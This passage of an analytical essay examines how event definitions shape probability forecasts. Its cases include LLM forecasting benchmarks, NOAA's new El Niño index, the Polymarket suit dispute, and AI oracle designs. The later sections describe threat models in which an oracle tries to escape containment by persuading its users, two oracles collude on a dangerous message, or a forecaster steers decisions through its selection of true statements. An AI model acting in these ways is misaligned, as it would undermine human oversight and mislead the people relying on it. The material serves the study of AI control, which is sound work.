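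The published transcripts show how the model learned to hedge. One question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July, and the correct answer was India. The model's answer was South Korea at 85% probability before training, South Korea at 60% partway through, and China at 30% later. It named a single country each time, but with a lower probability as training went on.

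In another transcript, the model reasons about the scoring rule given in its prompt. It notes that a higher number scores better if it is right and a lower one scores better if it is wrong, adds "I need to be honest about my confidence", and settles on 60%. A model that can reason this way about its number could presumably also reason about its wording, if the wording affected the score.

### From 745,000 drafts to 52,183 questions

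With a strict judge, the forecaster has little control over its categories. The question writer mostly chooses them, and in this project that writer was also a language model. Chandak and colleagues gave DeepSeek-v3 about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 and asked for three questions from each. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked the drafts, and the questions that passed make up the OpenForesight dataset.

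| Stage | Questions left | What the stage removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts | 744,963 | |
| Validity check | 295,274 | Questions that the article doesn't clearly settle, or that have several right answers |
| Best question | 157,260 | All but one question per article |
| Leak removal | 150,500 | Questions that still give away their answer after editing |
| Answer type | 62,279 | Questions with numbers as answers |
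| Date | 52,183 | Questions settled before 2024 |

Over 40% of the questions that reached the leak stage contained their own answer, and training on leaky questions made the model a worse forecaster. Training on 10,000 cleaned questions worked better than training on 30,000 uncleaned ones. When another model, Qwen3-32B, could read the source articles, it gave the expected answer to 95% of the final questions.

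The filters also affect which kinds of questions the forecaster trains on. The answer-type stage removes nearly six in ten of the questions that reach it, including those with numeric answers such as death tolls, inflation rates, vote shares and surge heights. The instructions to the question writer also rule out ranges and thresholds by forbidding answers like "above" some level or "between" two levels. These numeric outcomes are the ones a forecaster can divide into categories in the most ways. The remaining answers are mostly names, with people making up about 45% and places another 20%. A question like "Which town will the surge hit first?" might therefore pass the filters.

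Events that don't happen are also hard to turn into questions, because the answer has to be a term of one to three words that appears in the article and describes something that has already taken place. The tariff question therefore assumes that some country will face a new 25% tariff. A forecaster that thought such an announcement unlikely couldn't say so, and the probability it gave India would be conditional on an announcement.

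This could mislead someone who reads the forecast on its own. For example, a question written after a flood might ask which district the storm will flood, and a model might answer "the old harbour, 60%". If the model thought the chance of any flood was 25%, the chance of a flood in the old harbour would be 15%. The 60% is correct for the question as written, but a resident who sees only the answer would probably take it as the chance of being flooded.

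The question writer, a language model, also sets how detailed the answer must be. If the answer is a date, its instructions tell it to specify whether the forecaster must give a year, a month or an exact day. This gives the forecaster a clear standard, so it can't get credit for a vague answer like "some time in summer". But the question writer sets that standard after seeing the outcome, and it relies on whatever detail a journalist chose to report.

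People also filtered the test set, rejecting questions that were too local, had several possible answers, or had an answer that was already common knowledge. This makes the test fairer, but it excludes local questions that residents might most want answered.

### Labels in two 2026 benchmarks

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, give the model almost no freedom in naming outcomes. They replay events from the prediction market Polymarket and let models search only news published up to a given date. Polymarket's list of outcomes is fixed, and a model has to copy each label exactly, including spaces and punctuation. If it writes an unlisted label, the probability it gave that label still counts in the Brier score, and the real outcome gets a probability of zero.

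The example forecast in their prompt shows how harsh this rule can be. It gives Leeds United FC 50%, Manchester City FC 33% and a draw 17%. If Leeds wins, the Brier score is about 0.39, on a scale where 2 is the worst. If the model had left out "FC" after "Leeds United", the same result would score about 1.39. The rule stops a model from gaining by being vague, but it makes the score measure careful copying as well as forecasting skill.

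Typographical differences between outcome labels can affect a study's conclusions. Ye and colleagues found that models that recorded more new evidence also improved more as an event unfolded, with a correlation of 0.74 across 12 models. The correlation fell to 0.60 when the researchers ignored these typographical differences.

A forecast that the program can't read at all counts as equal shares for every outcome. This is generous, because equal shares would have scored 0.771 on average. Without research tools, four of the 12 models did worse than that, so they would have scored better if all their forecasts had been unreadable. With tools, all 12 beat equal shares.

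The benchmark's designers also choose which events to keep, and one of their filters depends on the outcome, because it uses how the market's probability for that outcome moved over time. As written, the formula keeps an event where that probability climbed steadily from 40% to 60% but removes one where it slid from 60% to 40%. The market's forecasts beat every model's, and this filter probably inflates their measured accuracy, but not by much, since the stage that includes it removed only 45 of 423 test events.

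*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) allows more freedom. Its 345 questions are mostly yes-or-no, but some are multiple-choice and others ask for a quantity or a date. On a multiple-choice question, the model submits one option and its confidence, and the benchmark applies the Brier penalty without a point for correctness. As with "Atlantis", an option that is sure to be wrong would get a perfect score if submitted at zero confidence. Chi and colleagues call this a "reduced" rule, needed because they record only one option per forecast. They also report accuracy, which would expose a model that exploited the rule, and they use the scores to compare models rather than to train them.

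For quantities, the model can give a single figure or a range. A single figure counts as correct if it lies within 10% of the true value. A range counts as correct if it contains the true value, and the published rule has no penalty for width. If the surge peaks at 2 m, "2.3 m" is wrong and "0 to 20 m" is correct. The people who ranked estimates for Yaniv and Foster would have found the second answer of little use, but an accuracy table counts it the same as a good forecast. Chi and colleagues leave quantities out of the Brier score, so a model doesn't have to give a confidence level for its range.

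They also use a language model as a judge, but only when a yes-or-no or multiple-choice answer is worded differently from the stored option. The judge then only has to match the answer to one of the existing options, whereas for a fully free-form question it would have to decide how much detail is enough.

### Signs of drift towards vaguer answers

Chandak and colleagues measured accuracy, calibration and consistency, but not whether answers became less specific during training. A large drift toward vaguer answers is unlikely, because the questions state what form the answer should take, the model is told to use no more than a few words, and the judge is told to match strictly while allowing for common aliases.

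The researchers also used different models to judge answers in training and in the final test, so that the test score would suffer if the forecaster had learned tricks that worked only on the first judge. Qwen3-4B, a small model, judged answers during training, and Llama-4-Scout judged the test. The two agreed on about 97% of answers in a sample, and the researchers agreed with them on more than 95%. However, this check would miss an answer that both judges wrongly accepted, and high overall agreement is little evidence of agreement on vague answers if the sample contained few of them.

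Another check is to ask about the broad event and the narrow one separately. A model that assigns "Germany" 40% should assign "an EU country" at least as much. Chandak and colleagues ran such checks on long-range yes-or-no questions, measuring how much a trader could gain from the model's contradictions. After training, violations fell from 0.010 to 0.003 between an event and its consequences, and from 0.030 to 0.020 between two wordings of the same question, but rose from 0.043 to 0.063 between an event and its opposite. Training on free-form forecasting therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's probabilities consistent across different descriptions of the same outcome.

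Damani and colleagues tested something closer to free-form answers. They had their model answer each question several times and compared its stated confidence each time it gave the same answer. Training with the Brier term made these confidence levels more similar, and the model was less often highly confident in two contradictory answers. The test only covers repeated answers at one level of detail, so it doesn't show whether the model gives compatible probabilities to "Berlin", "Germany" and "an EU country".

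It would be fairly easy to test for drift directly by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with a strict judge and one with a judge that accepts any true answer, and counting how often each copy names a country, a region or a continent. The questions would have to leave the level of detail open, whereas those in OpenForesight were written carefully to avoid this. People who ask a chatbot what is likely to happen seldom specify the level of detail, and they usually have no stored answer to judge the reply against.

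## Forecasting services that define the events they forecast

Public agencies wrote their own event definitions long before language models did. They also keep decades of measurements, so when an agency changes a definition, anyone can apply the old and new versions to the same data. The US Climate Prediction Center, a branch of the National Weather Service, changed its definitions of El Niño and La Niña on 1 February 2026 by adopting a new index.

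Every few years, the surface of the east-central tropical Pacific becomes unusually warm for most of a year. Forecasters call this El Niño. They call unusually cool periods La Niña and everything in between neutral. El Niño and La Niña shift rainfall and storms across much of the world, so farmers and emergency managers follow the forecasts.

### Two ways to measure a warm ocean

Both indices start from the temperature of one large rectangle of ocean, the Niño 3.4 region, averaged over three months. The old index is the difference between that temperature and a 30-year average for the same region. The new one also subtracts the amount by which the whole tropical ocean, from 20°N to 20°S, differs from its own average. If $T$ is the region's departure from average and $M$ is the departure for the wider tropics, the new index is

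$$k\,(T - M),$$

where the constant $k$ makes the new index vary as much as the old one. On either index, El Niño begins half a degree Celsius above zero and La Niña half a degree below.

Suppose the wider tropics are 0.4 °C warmer than average, and take $k=1$ for simplicity. The region then has to be 0.9 °C above its own average to count as El Niño, but only 0.1 °C below it to count as La Niña. The thresholds are fixed on the new index, but on the old one they shift whenever the wider tropics warm or cool. The two sets of categories are like Miller's two descriptions of the tides, in that neither is a coarser version of the other.

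Timofeyeva (2026), in *Public Information Statement 26-05*, gave two reasons for the change. The new index depends less on which 30 years the agency uses as its average, which makes it easier to compare events across a long record. It also more closely follows changes in tropical rainfall, which drive the effects on weather elsewhere. Dependence on the 30-year average becomes a bigger problem as the oceans warm, because an average of past decades makes today's water look warm even when conditions in the Pacific are otherwise normal.

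Outside researchers mostly agree. Henson reports in *A new and better way to keep tabs on El Niño* that the weather services of Australia and New Zealand had already switched. Michael Tippett of Columbia University, whose group compared several indices as guides to Atlantic tropical cyclones, told Henson that the newer ones had "modest but statistically detectable advantages". NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, says in its press release *Prolonged period of above-average temperatures in the equatorial Pacific* (2026) that its forecasters had monitored both indices since 2021 before choosing between them.

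The National Weather Service maintains in *Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)*, a circular for users, that the new index doesn't redefine the phenomenon but "measures it more effectively". That is reasonable if El Niño means the whole interaction between ocean and atmosphere, since any index is only a way of measuring that interaction. But a probability needs an outcome that somebody can check, and the new index is used to verify the Climate Prediction Center's *Official NOAA CPC ENSO Probabilities* (2026), so the event has changed for anyone scoring them.

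In a notice published on 13 January, 19 days before the change took effect, Timofeyeva promised that the agency would keep updating the old index. It has done so, and the Climate Prediction Center's *Cold & Warm Episodes by Season (ERSSTv6)* still lists the old values, with a note on which index is now official.

### Winters that changed category

The agency also applied the new index to past years. It counts an event in the historical record only if the index stays beyond the threshold for five consecutive overlapping three-month seasons. The circular lists the winters whose status changed.

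| | No longer an event | Newly an event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| El Niño | 1958–59, 2014–15, 2019–20 | 1992–93 |
| La Niña | 1971–72, 1974–75 | 2024–25, 2025–26 |

(The last winter was still in progress when the agency published the list.)

The record since 1950 now has a net two fewer El Niños and the same number of La Niñas, so a baseline distribution built from the whole record would barely change. One built from the past dozen years would change more, because two of the three El Niños removed and both of the La Niñas added fall in that period.

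A forecaster can announce an event that never enters the record, as happened in the winter of 2025–26. In October 2025, the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2025), still using the old index, reported that La Niña conditions had emerged. The old index then stayed beyond the threshold for only three seasons, two fewer than the five needed to count as an event. On the new index, the cool spell lasted at least seven seasons.

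Some events changed strength category instead. The El Niño of 2023–24 peaked at +2.1 °C on the old index and +1.5 °C on the new one. NOAA calls an El Niño "very strong" above 2 °C, so this one lost that label, although the agency notes that the change doesn't alter the effects it had on the weather.

Whether a winter counts as an El Niño also depends on the source of the temperature data. NOAA PSL's *PSL Data Notices* (2026) announced on 3 August that the official index had moved to a newer reconstruction of past sea temperatures. *El Niño and La Niña Years and Intensities* (Null, 2026), a private meteorologist's table based on the newer data, lists 1958–59 and 2014–15 as El Niños again. In each case, one three-month value had risen from +0.4 to +0.5 °C, which completed a run of five. Null counts a value of exactly +0.5 °C, but the agency's historical rule requires more than that, so the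 official list might still leave them out.

### The same months on both indices

The Pacific warmed quickly in the first half of 2026, and the two indices crossed their thresholds at different times. The new-index values below are from the Climate Prediction Center's *Cold & Warm Episodes by Season (ERSSTv5)*.

| Season in 2026 | Old index | New index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December–February | −0.4 °C, neutral | −0.9 °C, La Niña |
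| January–March | −0.2 °C, neutral | −0.7 °C, La Niña |
| February–April | +0.1 °C, neutral | −0.4 °C, neutral |
| March–May | +0.5 °C, on the line | 0.0 °C, neutral |
| April–June | +0.9 °C, El Niño | +0.5 °C, on the line |

The two columns use different versions of the temperature data, but this hardly affects the comparison. Null's new-index values use the same version as the old-index column, and they differ from the table's new-index values only for January–March, by 0.1 °C.

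In two of these seasons, the same water was neutral on one index and La Niña on the other. In two more, the rounded figures aren't precise enough to determine the category on one of the indices. The agency's rule is inconsistent at exactly 0.5 °C, because Timofeyeva defines current El Niño conditions as 0.5 °C "or greater" and past events as greater than 0.5 °C.

### 80% neutral or 70% El Niño

Probabilities for the coming months differed even more. The International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI), at Columbia University, kept the traditional index. On 9 April, the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) gave an 80% chance of neutral conditions for April–June. Eleven days later, IRI's *April 2026 Quick Look* (2026) gave a 70% chance of El Niño for the same three months.

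Both forecasts have to be put on the same index to show how much the two bodies really disagreed about the ocean. The headlines alone would give the impression of a sharp disagreement. IRI averages many models' predictions and places a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the result. From December–February to March–May, the old index was half a degree higher than the new one, so El Niño on the new index corresponds roughly to more than +1.0 °C on the old one, and La Niña to anything below zero.

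The calculation also needs the width of the curve, assumed here to be a standard deviation of 0.35 °C. IRI's February probabilities for May–July imply a little under 0.5 °C, but the assumed value is smaller because nearer seasons should be easier to predict. A 70% chance of exceeding +0.5 °C then puts the centre of the curve at about +0.68 °C and gives an 18% chance of exceeding +1.0 °C. The table applies the same method to two other forecasts, including one from IRI's *February 2026 Quick Look* (2026). In the first two rows, whatever probability the Center didn't give to neutral is assumed to belong to the event listed.

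| Event | Month of forecast | IRI, old index | IRI, converted to new index | Climate Prediction Center, new index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| La Niña in February–April | February | 4% | 37% | 40% |
| El Niño in April–June | April | 70% | 18% | 20% |
| El Niño in May–July | April | 88% | 40% | 61% |

In the first two rows, the definition alone could account for nearly all of the difference. In the third, comparing the published percentages directly makes the Center look less confident than IRI that El Niño was coming, but after the conversion it looks more confident.

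The conversion is rough. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.4 °C instead changes the converted figures by up to ten percentage points. The gap between the indices also narrowed to 0.4 °C by April–June, which would raise the last two figures to 27% and 51%. The first two rows don't prove that the forecasters held the same beliefs, since several differences could have cancelled out. IRI notes that the Center's forecasters use judgment as well as models, and that its own forecast starts from later observations. IRI also uses a different temperature dataset, which can differ from the one behind the official record by up to half a degree.

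By summer the ocean was so warm that the choice of index no longer affected the main forecast. IRI's *June 2026 Quick Look* (2026) gave El Niño a 100% chance for June–August, and so did the Center in July. Any dispute was now over whether El Niño was "strong" or "very strong". IRI's *October 2026 Quick Look* (2026) puts July–September at +2.46 °C on the traditional index, which is "very strong", while Null has +1.7 °C on the new one, which is "strong". Some of that gap may again come from the data.

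### Forecasts made before the change

Changing a definition can also change the score of an existing forecast. IRI's *January 2026 Quick Look* (2026) gave January–March a 69% chance of being neutral and a 31% chance of being La Niña. The season was neutral on the old index, so the yes-or-no Brier penalty for the 69% is $(1-0.69)^2$, or about 0.10. On the new index the season was La Niña, so the penalty would be $0.69^2$, or about 0.48.

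IRI still uses the old index, so the first score is the fair one. The Center's October forecast is harder to score. It gave a 55% chance of a change to neutral in January–March, but by the end of those months the agency had adopted an index that classified them as La Niña. The honest way to score the forecast is by the definition in force when the agency issued it. Strict propriety depends on this, because a forecaster can't report its true probability for an event that someone will define later. Such scoring is possible because the old index is still published.

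### A 30% chance of rain

An agency can keep one definition for decades and still leave people unsure which event it means. The Weather Service's chance of rain refers to any given point in the forecast area. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast meant. The standard reading is that rain follows on three out of ten days with conditions like today's. A majority chose this reading only in New York. People in the four European cities thought it the least appropriate of the readings offered, and preferred "30% of the time", followed by "in 30% of the area".

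Americans outside New York may do no better than the Europeans. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Weather Forecasts*, Morss, Demuth and Lazo (2008) asked a national sample what a 60% chance of rain means, and only about a fifth chose the answer that it will rain on 60% of days like tomorrow. Their list of answers was longer than the one used in New York, which probably explains some of the difference.

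These mistakes concern the event, not the arithmetic of probability, as Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues had already concluded in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1980). And one of them is close to being right in some weather. The average chance of rain at a point is

$$C \times A,$$

where $C$ is the chance that rain falls anywhere in the area and $A$ is the share of the area that gets wet if it does. Scattered showers that are certain to cover 30% of a county give every point a 30% chance, if they are equally likely to fall anywhere. So does a large storm that has a 30% chance of arriving and would soak the whole county. Someone planning a wedding can treat the two forecasts alike. A manager who has to send out a repair crew if it rains anywhere in the county can't, because the chance of needing the crew is 100% in the first case and 30% in the second.

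The surveys measured how people interpreted the wording, but not whether they acted on the forecasts, for example by taking an umbrella. Someone who misreads "30%" may still have learned from experience how often it rains after that forecast.

### A disputed suit

On a prediction exchange, the definition of an event determines who gets paid. In the market experiments on sports, the number of games a team had won was not open to dispute, but events defined in ordinary words are easier to dispute. In 2025 the exchange Polymarket offered a contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He had worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's full-scale invasion. Traders staked more than $200 million on the question.

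Polymarket wrote the rules for its contract on whether Zelenskyy would wear a suit. The contract would pay "yes" if photographs or video showed him in one between 22 May and 30 June, as judged by a consensus of credible reporting. In late June, he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket with matching trousers. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, others disagreed, and traders challenged the proposed result.

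Holders of a digital token made the final ruling, "no", by voting through UMA, a separate system that Polymarket relies on to settle disputed outcomes. Holders with more tokens get more votes. UMA doesn't prevent voters from having money on the result, which was one of the losing traders' complaints.

Once everyone could see the same photographs, the price was mainly a forecast of the vote, however sure traders were about the jacket. It would have been a mistake to read it as the probability that Zelenskyy would dress formally. Similarly, a language model that states the chance that a judge will accept its answer is forecasting the judge's decision.

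Polymarket defined the event, but left traders to supply the probability and token holders to interpret the wording. The Climate Prediction Center defines El Niño, forecasts it and calculates the index that settles the forecast. This has the advantage that the people who understand the ocean best write the definition, and a numerical threshold leaves much less to interpret than the word "suit". But outsiders can check the agency's work only if it publishes enough data, as it does here.

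### Did readers act differently?

The El Niño figures show that changing an event's definition can make it improbable rather than probable, even if the forecaster's beliefs about the ocean stay the same. They don't show how readers responded. A grain trader might have bought based on IRI's 70% figure and held off based on the Center's 80% figure, or might have ignored both categories and looked at the temperatures.

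Climate Impact Company, a private firm that sells forecasts, clearly expects the labels to matter. Its *Support To Keep U.S. Warm Increasing; Comments on New NOAA RONI Index* calls the change to the new index problematic, partly because agricultural commodity markets watch these indices, but gives no evidence about trades.

Henson recounts that the La Niña of 2016–17 had worse effects than forecasters expected, including a severe failure of the autumn rains in the Horn of Africa. In the current tables it reaches −0.5 °C on the old index and −1.1 °C on the relative index. In a 2021 paper arguing for the relative index, Geert Jan van Oldenborgh and colleagues suggested that more attention and lead time could have allowed earlier action and prevented some of the suffering. This is plausible, but it assumes that governments and aid agencies would have responded to a stronger index value, which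 can't be tested.

The spring of 2026 offers a better opportunity. For several months the Center and IRI published very different percentages for the same water, and different people presumably relied on each. A researcher could compare the planting, insurance or relief decisions of the two groups. The groups would have to be similar in other respects, which is unlikely if, for example, American farmers mostly follow the American agency. It would be easier to show both forecasts to randomly chosen farmers and ask what they would plant, although their answers would be weaker evidence than what they actually planted.

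## Designs that limit a forecaster's choice of events

A study of farmers could measure how much an event definition matters, but it wouldn't stop a forecaster from picking the definitions that suit it. Several designs might prevent this. The most detailed is the Scientist AI, a forecaster that Bengio and colleagues hope will have no stake in what its readers do.

### How a Scientist AI would answer a question

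The Predictor is a model that takes a statement, such as "the surge will exceed 2 m at the harbour gauge tonight", along with some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. A second model, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that are relevant to the answer, such as "the wind will turn onshore before high tide". The Scaffold is code that calls the Predictor and controls which answers reach the user.

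The training data distinguish facts from claims. If a newspaper reports that the sea wall is sound, the data record only that the newspaper made the claim, and the Predictor does not take the wall's soundness as settled. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to learn about the world from such records without learning to imitate the people who made the claims.

Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs once one has taken account of the data:

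$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

Here $y$ is the statement, $x$ the context, $P_0$ the starting beliefs (the prior) and $D_n$ a fixed set of $n$ training records. For a given question, nothing on the right-hand side depends on what a reader would do with the answer. A Predictor that reached this target couldn't adjust its answer to keep a port open, though it could still be wrong if the data were poor.

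Real training does not fully reach its target, so the argument also requires that training never reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of the effects of its answers. This rule covers the training objective, how the model updates and the choice of which saved version to keep. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous Predictor could then arise only by accident, and that this is very unlikely because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a harm requires 10,000 wrong safety judgments. If 1% of comparable Predictors make each error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is $10^{-20000}$. Their theorem doesn't require independence, but it assumes that training won't happen to concentrate on the rare dangerous Predictors.

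### Honest answers to chosen questions

A forecaster can steer a decision by choosing which events to forecast, even if all its probabilities are correct. A perfect Predictor could report either a 90% chance that "the surge stays under 3 m", which leaves the port open, or a 26% chance that "the surge exceeds 2 m", which closes it.

Bengio and colleagues don't claim to rule out harm from well-chosen true answers. They separately assume that a perfectly honest Predictor, with its safety check in place, would be safe enough over a whole deployment. That assumption would cover this kind of harm, and designers would have to check it for each use. Bengio and colleagues also warn that many releases, each acceptable alone, could add up to a larger effect.

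The Predictor answers questions supplied by a separate process, which Bengio and colleagues call a "run-time query-selection process". This could be a user, a fixed program or another AI model. The Scaffold may even call a goal-directed model that its designers don't trust. If that model drafts the questions, it has the same freedom to choose events as the storm office, even if the Predictor is honest.

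The Explainer does write statements, and they can affect the answer. The system can average the Predictor's probabilities over the possible truth values of an intermediate statement $z$:

$$Q(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z) + Q(\text{not } z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, \text{not } z),$$

where $Q$ is the probability the Predictor gives. If these probabilities are consistent, the average always equals the direct answer, so the choice of $z$ makes no difference. A partly trained Predictor may be inconsistent. Suppose it gives an onshore wind a 40% chance, and puts the chance of more than 2 m at 50% with that wind and 10% without it. The average is 26%. Suppose it also gives a 30% chance that the storm slows down offshore, and puts the chance of more than 2 m at 40% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. That average is 19%, and the port stays open. (The figures are invented.) Training penalises such contradictions,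 but until it removes them, the Explainer's choice can change the harbour master's decision.

The Explainer's task is to propose the statements most relevant to explaining the question. If the question involves somebody's claim, Bengio and colleagues require the list to include whether the claim is true. They also suggest showing users the intermediate statements as an explanation. That would make the reasoning easier to check, but it would also give readers new possibilities to consider, such as a harbour master reading that the storm may slow down, even if the forecast is still 26%.

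Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for choices made outside the Predictor, including whether to release an answer and which to choose among answers that are each consistent. This requirement would apply to a Scaffold choosing among the storm office's six announcements. But most of the criteria they suggest, such as calibration on past data, can't be used to choose among six true statements about water that forecasts don't affect.

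One of their criteria can distinguish between the announcements. It favours the answer with the lowest predicted risk of a harm that the designers have named. If the harm is damage to ships, the Scaffold would announce the 26% chance of more than 2 m, because the port would then close. The other storm has an 80% chance of exceeding 1 m but only a 10% chance of exceeding 2 m. The same criterion favours announcing "over 1 m, 80%", which steers the harbour master into closing the port needlessly, even though the announcement is true and the criterion is open to inspection.

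The basic safety check is weaker. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk too much compared with withholding it. "Under 3 m, 90%" passes easily, because the port would have stayed open anyway. The check doesn't test whether another true answer would have been more useful.

### Lists of permitted answers

Designers could instead stop the forecaster from wording its own answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick from a list of answers that people have approved in advance. They assume the oracle would escape if it could and that some message would persuade its users to release it, so the list must exclude any such message. In the most extreme version, the only answers are yes and no. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the list "partially defines the question". With a list of companies, for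 example, the question could be which one's share price will do best.

A list short enough to be safe may be too short for a useful forecast. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers. If they use all 32 as evenly spaced probabilities from 0% to 100% for the event "over 2 m", the oracle can answer 25.8%, and the port closes. If they want probabilities for all four bands, 32 answers are only enough for forecasts in which every probability is a multiple of one third. The closest such forecast, by squared distance, gives two thirds to "under 1 m", one third to "1 to 2 m" and zero to the two higher bands, so the port stays open. The designers therefore need to know which event matters before they write the list.

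Two oracles could each supply half of a ten-bit answer, but Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that they might collude by each supplying part of a dangerous message, unless people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Limiting the number of bits doesn't prevent steering, since three bits are enough to choose among the storm office's six announcements.

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for influencing readers. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone and scores it automatically once the outcome is known. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so it does best to answer as if nobody will read them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) develops a variant and warns that an oracle with much freedom in phrasing may choose words that make its prediction come true.

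An oracle with no interest in its readers still needs a way to choose an event. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a reward for naming a value and its probability, and show that the oracle should name the most likely value. One version of their formula is the same as the reward that Chandak and colleagues later called the Brier score. It too favours reassuring answers. If asked to name one of the four bands, the oracle would answer "under 1 m, 50%".

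### Letting the reader ask, or publishing the whole curve

Letting readers name the event works well for those who know what they need. A harbour master who asks for the chance of more than 2 m gets 26% and closes the port. But readers have to describe the event precisely enough for someone to check it. Armstrong and O'Rourke require the same of questions for their counterfactual oracle. Asking it whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. The forecaster can also still choose whether to answer. If it can decline without giving a reason, the harbour master again has to guess what silence means.

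Publishing the whole distribution would make most questions unnecessary. *The Gates Hillman prediction market* (Othman and Sandholm, 2013) gives an example of how a single figure can hide disagreement. If some people expect very low inflation and others very high, a middle value might be a good estimate of the average but a misleading basis for policy.

Full reporting is practical for the water level at one gauge. A forecaster could publish a curve showing the chance of exceeding each height, and a web page could let residents type in the height of their front door. The four bands are less helpful. Someone with a door at 2.5 m can learn only that the chance of water reaching it is between 10% and 26%, and must add the bands' probabilities correctly to work that out.

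The curve can't show whether the school and the hospital are likely to flood together. A complete forecast for 50 buildings, each of which may flood or stay dry, would need probabilities for more than a quadrillion combinations. Someone still has to choose which quantities get a curve and what the headline above each curve says.

### Traders who choose their own intervals

Prediction markets usually offer a list of events. Jörnell, Perez and Saguillo describe how Polymarket, the largest of them, creates a new market each time it lists an event. In *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities*, Dudík, Wang and colleagues (2021) let traders choose the endpoints of an interval and buy a claim that pays $1 if the outcome falls within it and nothing otherwise. Gao, Chen and Pennock, in *Betting on the Real Line*, had already studied markets of this kind.

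An automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell, prices every interval from a single distribution. If $\theta_\omega$ is the number of claims it has sold that pay out on outcome $\omega$, the price of an interval $E$ is

$$p_E = \frac{\sum_{\omega \in E} e^{\theta_\omega/b}}{\sum_{\omega} e^{\theta_\omega/b}}.$$

The operator sets $b$, which controls how much money it takes to move a price. Buying an interval multiplies the weight of every outcome inside it by the same factor, so the relative probabilities of the outcomes inside the interval stay the same, and so do those of the outcomes outside it. This update is Jeffrey conditioning, the rule the harbour master used to divide up the office's categories.

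Suppose the surge market pays in pounds, opens with prices that match past storms, and has $b$ set at £100. A trader who shares the office's beliefs buys only "over 1 m", until its price reaches 50p. The price of "over 2 m" rises from 6p to 15p, so a harbour master who relies on the market leaves the port open. The trader expects to make about £22. A trader who wants the port open can make money while withholding the information that would lead the harbour master to close it.

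Unlike the storm office, this trader has competitors. Anyone else who knows the office's full forecast can expect to make about £5 by correcting the remaining prices. But £5 is a weak incentive when the port's expected loss from staying open is £300,000 more than necessary. The operator can strengthen the incentive by raising $b$, but the operator's possible loss grows in proportion. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) treats such losses as the cost of gathering information.

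More precise bets also increase the amount the operator can lose. If all outcomes start at equal prices, the maximum loss is $b \ln N$, where $N$ is the number of outcomes. With $b$ = £100, that is £139 for four bands and £1,317 for the 524,288 possible values in an example based on an American share index. Dudík and colleagues therefore link several markets, from coarse to fine, and put less money behind the finer ones. The total possible loss can then stay below a fixed limit, however precise the bets become. But the operator has to decide how much money to risk at each level of detail, and so which distinctions matter.

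Traders can choose any range of surge heights, but the operator chose surge height as the subject, so a trader who expects the storm to flood the hospital road can't bet on that.

### Registered definitions and rival forecasts

An organiser can fix the heights, gauge, time window and data source before the office studies a storm. If the register has cuts at 1 m, 2 m and 3 m, and the office must publish a probability for every band, the harbour master can calculate the 26% and close the port. The office must publish every probability because otherwise it could choose a convenient event from the register.

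Registration works badly when something unexpected happens, such as a storm turning towards the river mouth when the list was written for the harbour. The organiser could allow late additions if the office marks them as late and keeps publishing the original list. An office that writes its own register could also, like the prosecutor, choose in advance the categories that serve its interests.

Another approach is to have a second system restate each forecast in different categories, which would require access to the office's full distribution. Suppose the office announces "under 3 m, 90%", and the second system adds "over 1 m, 50%". The harbour master's estimated probability of more than 2 m rises from 13.7% to 18.9%, and the port stays open. The port would close if the second system added "over 2 m, 26%" instead, so its choice of categories matters as much as the office's.

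The rival could keep adding true statements until no further one would change the reader's decision. For the harbour master, it could stop after giving the chance of more than 2 m. This rule would also correct the needless closure in the other storm, because the harbour master would reopen the port on learning that the chance of more than 2 m was 10%. But the rival would have to know what the reader is deciding and predict how they will respond. Armstrong and O'Rourke's warning about collusion also applies here, especially if one company trains both systems.

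Bengio and colleagues suggest a related check, which compares the Predictor's own answers across paraphrases, translations and statements that imply one another. This would catch an office that gave 26% for "over 2 m" and 30% for "over 3 m". The six announcements would pass because they are consistent.

### One canonical answer for each event

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) tries to remove a different choice, the choice among self-consistent answers when a forecast changes the probability of the event it describes. In the main example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. If the oracle announces 10% or 90%, the chance of success becomes the number announced. The same is true of 80%, though only precariously, so an oracle that has to give a self-consistent answer can choose among three.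 The counterfactual oracle avoids this by answering as if nobody will read the forecast, but Heitzig objects that the founder will read it, so the answer describes a situation that won't occur.

Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities. Let $f(C)$ be the probability the event would have if the oracle reported the set $C$. Readers may narrow the set down and act on any part of it, so Heitzig collects what would happen in every case:

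$$F(C) = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}.$$

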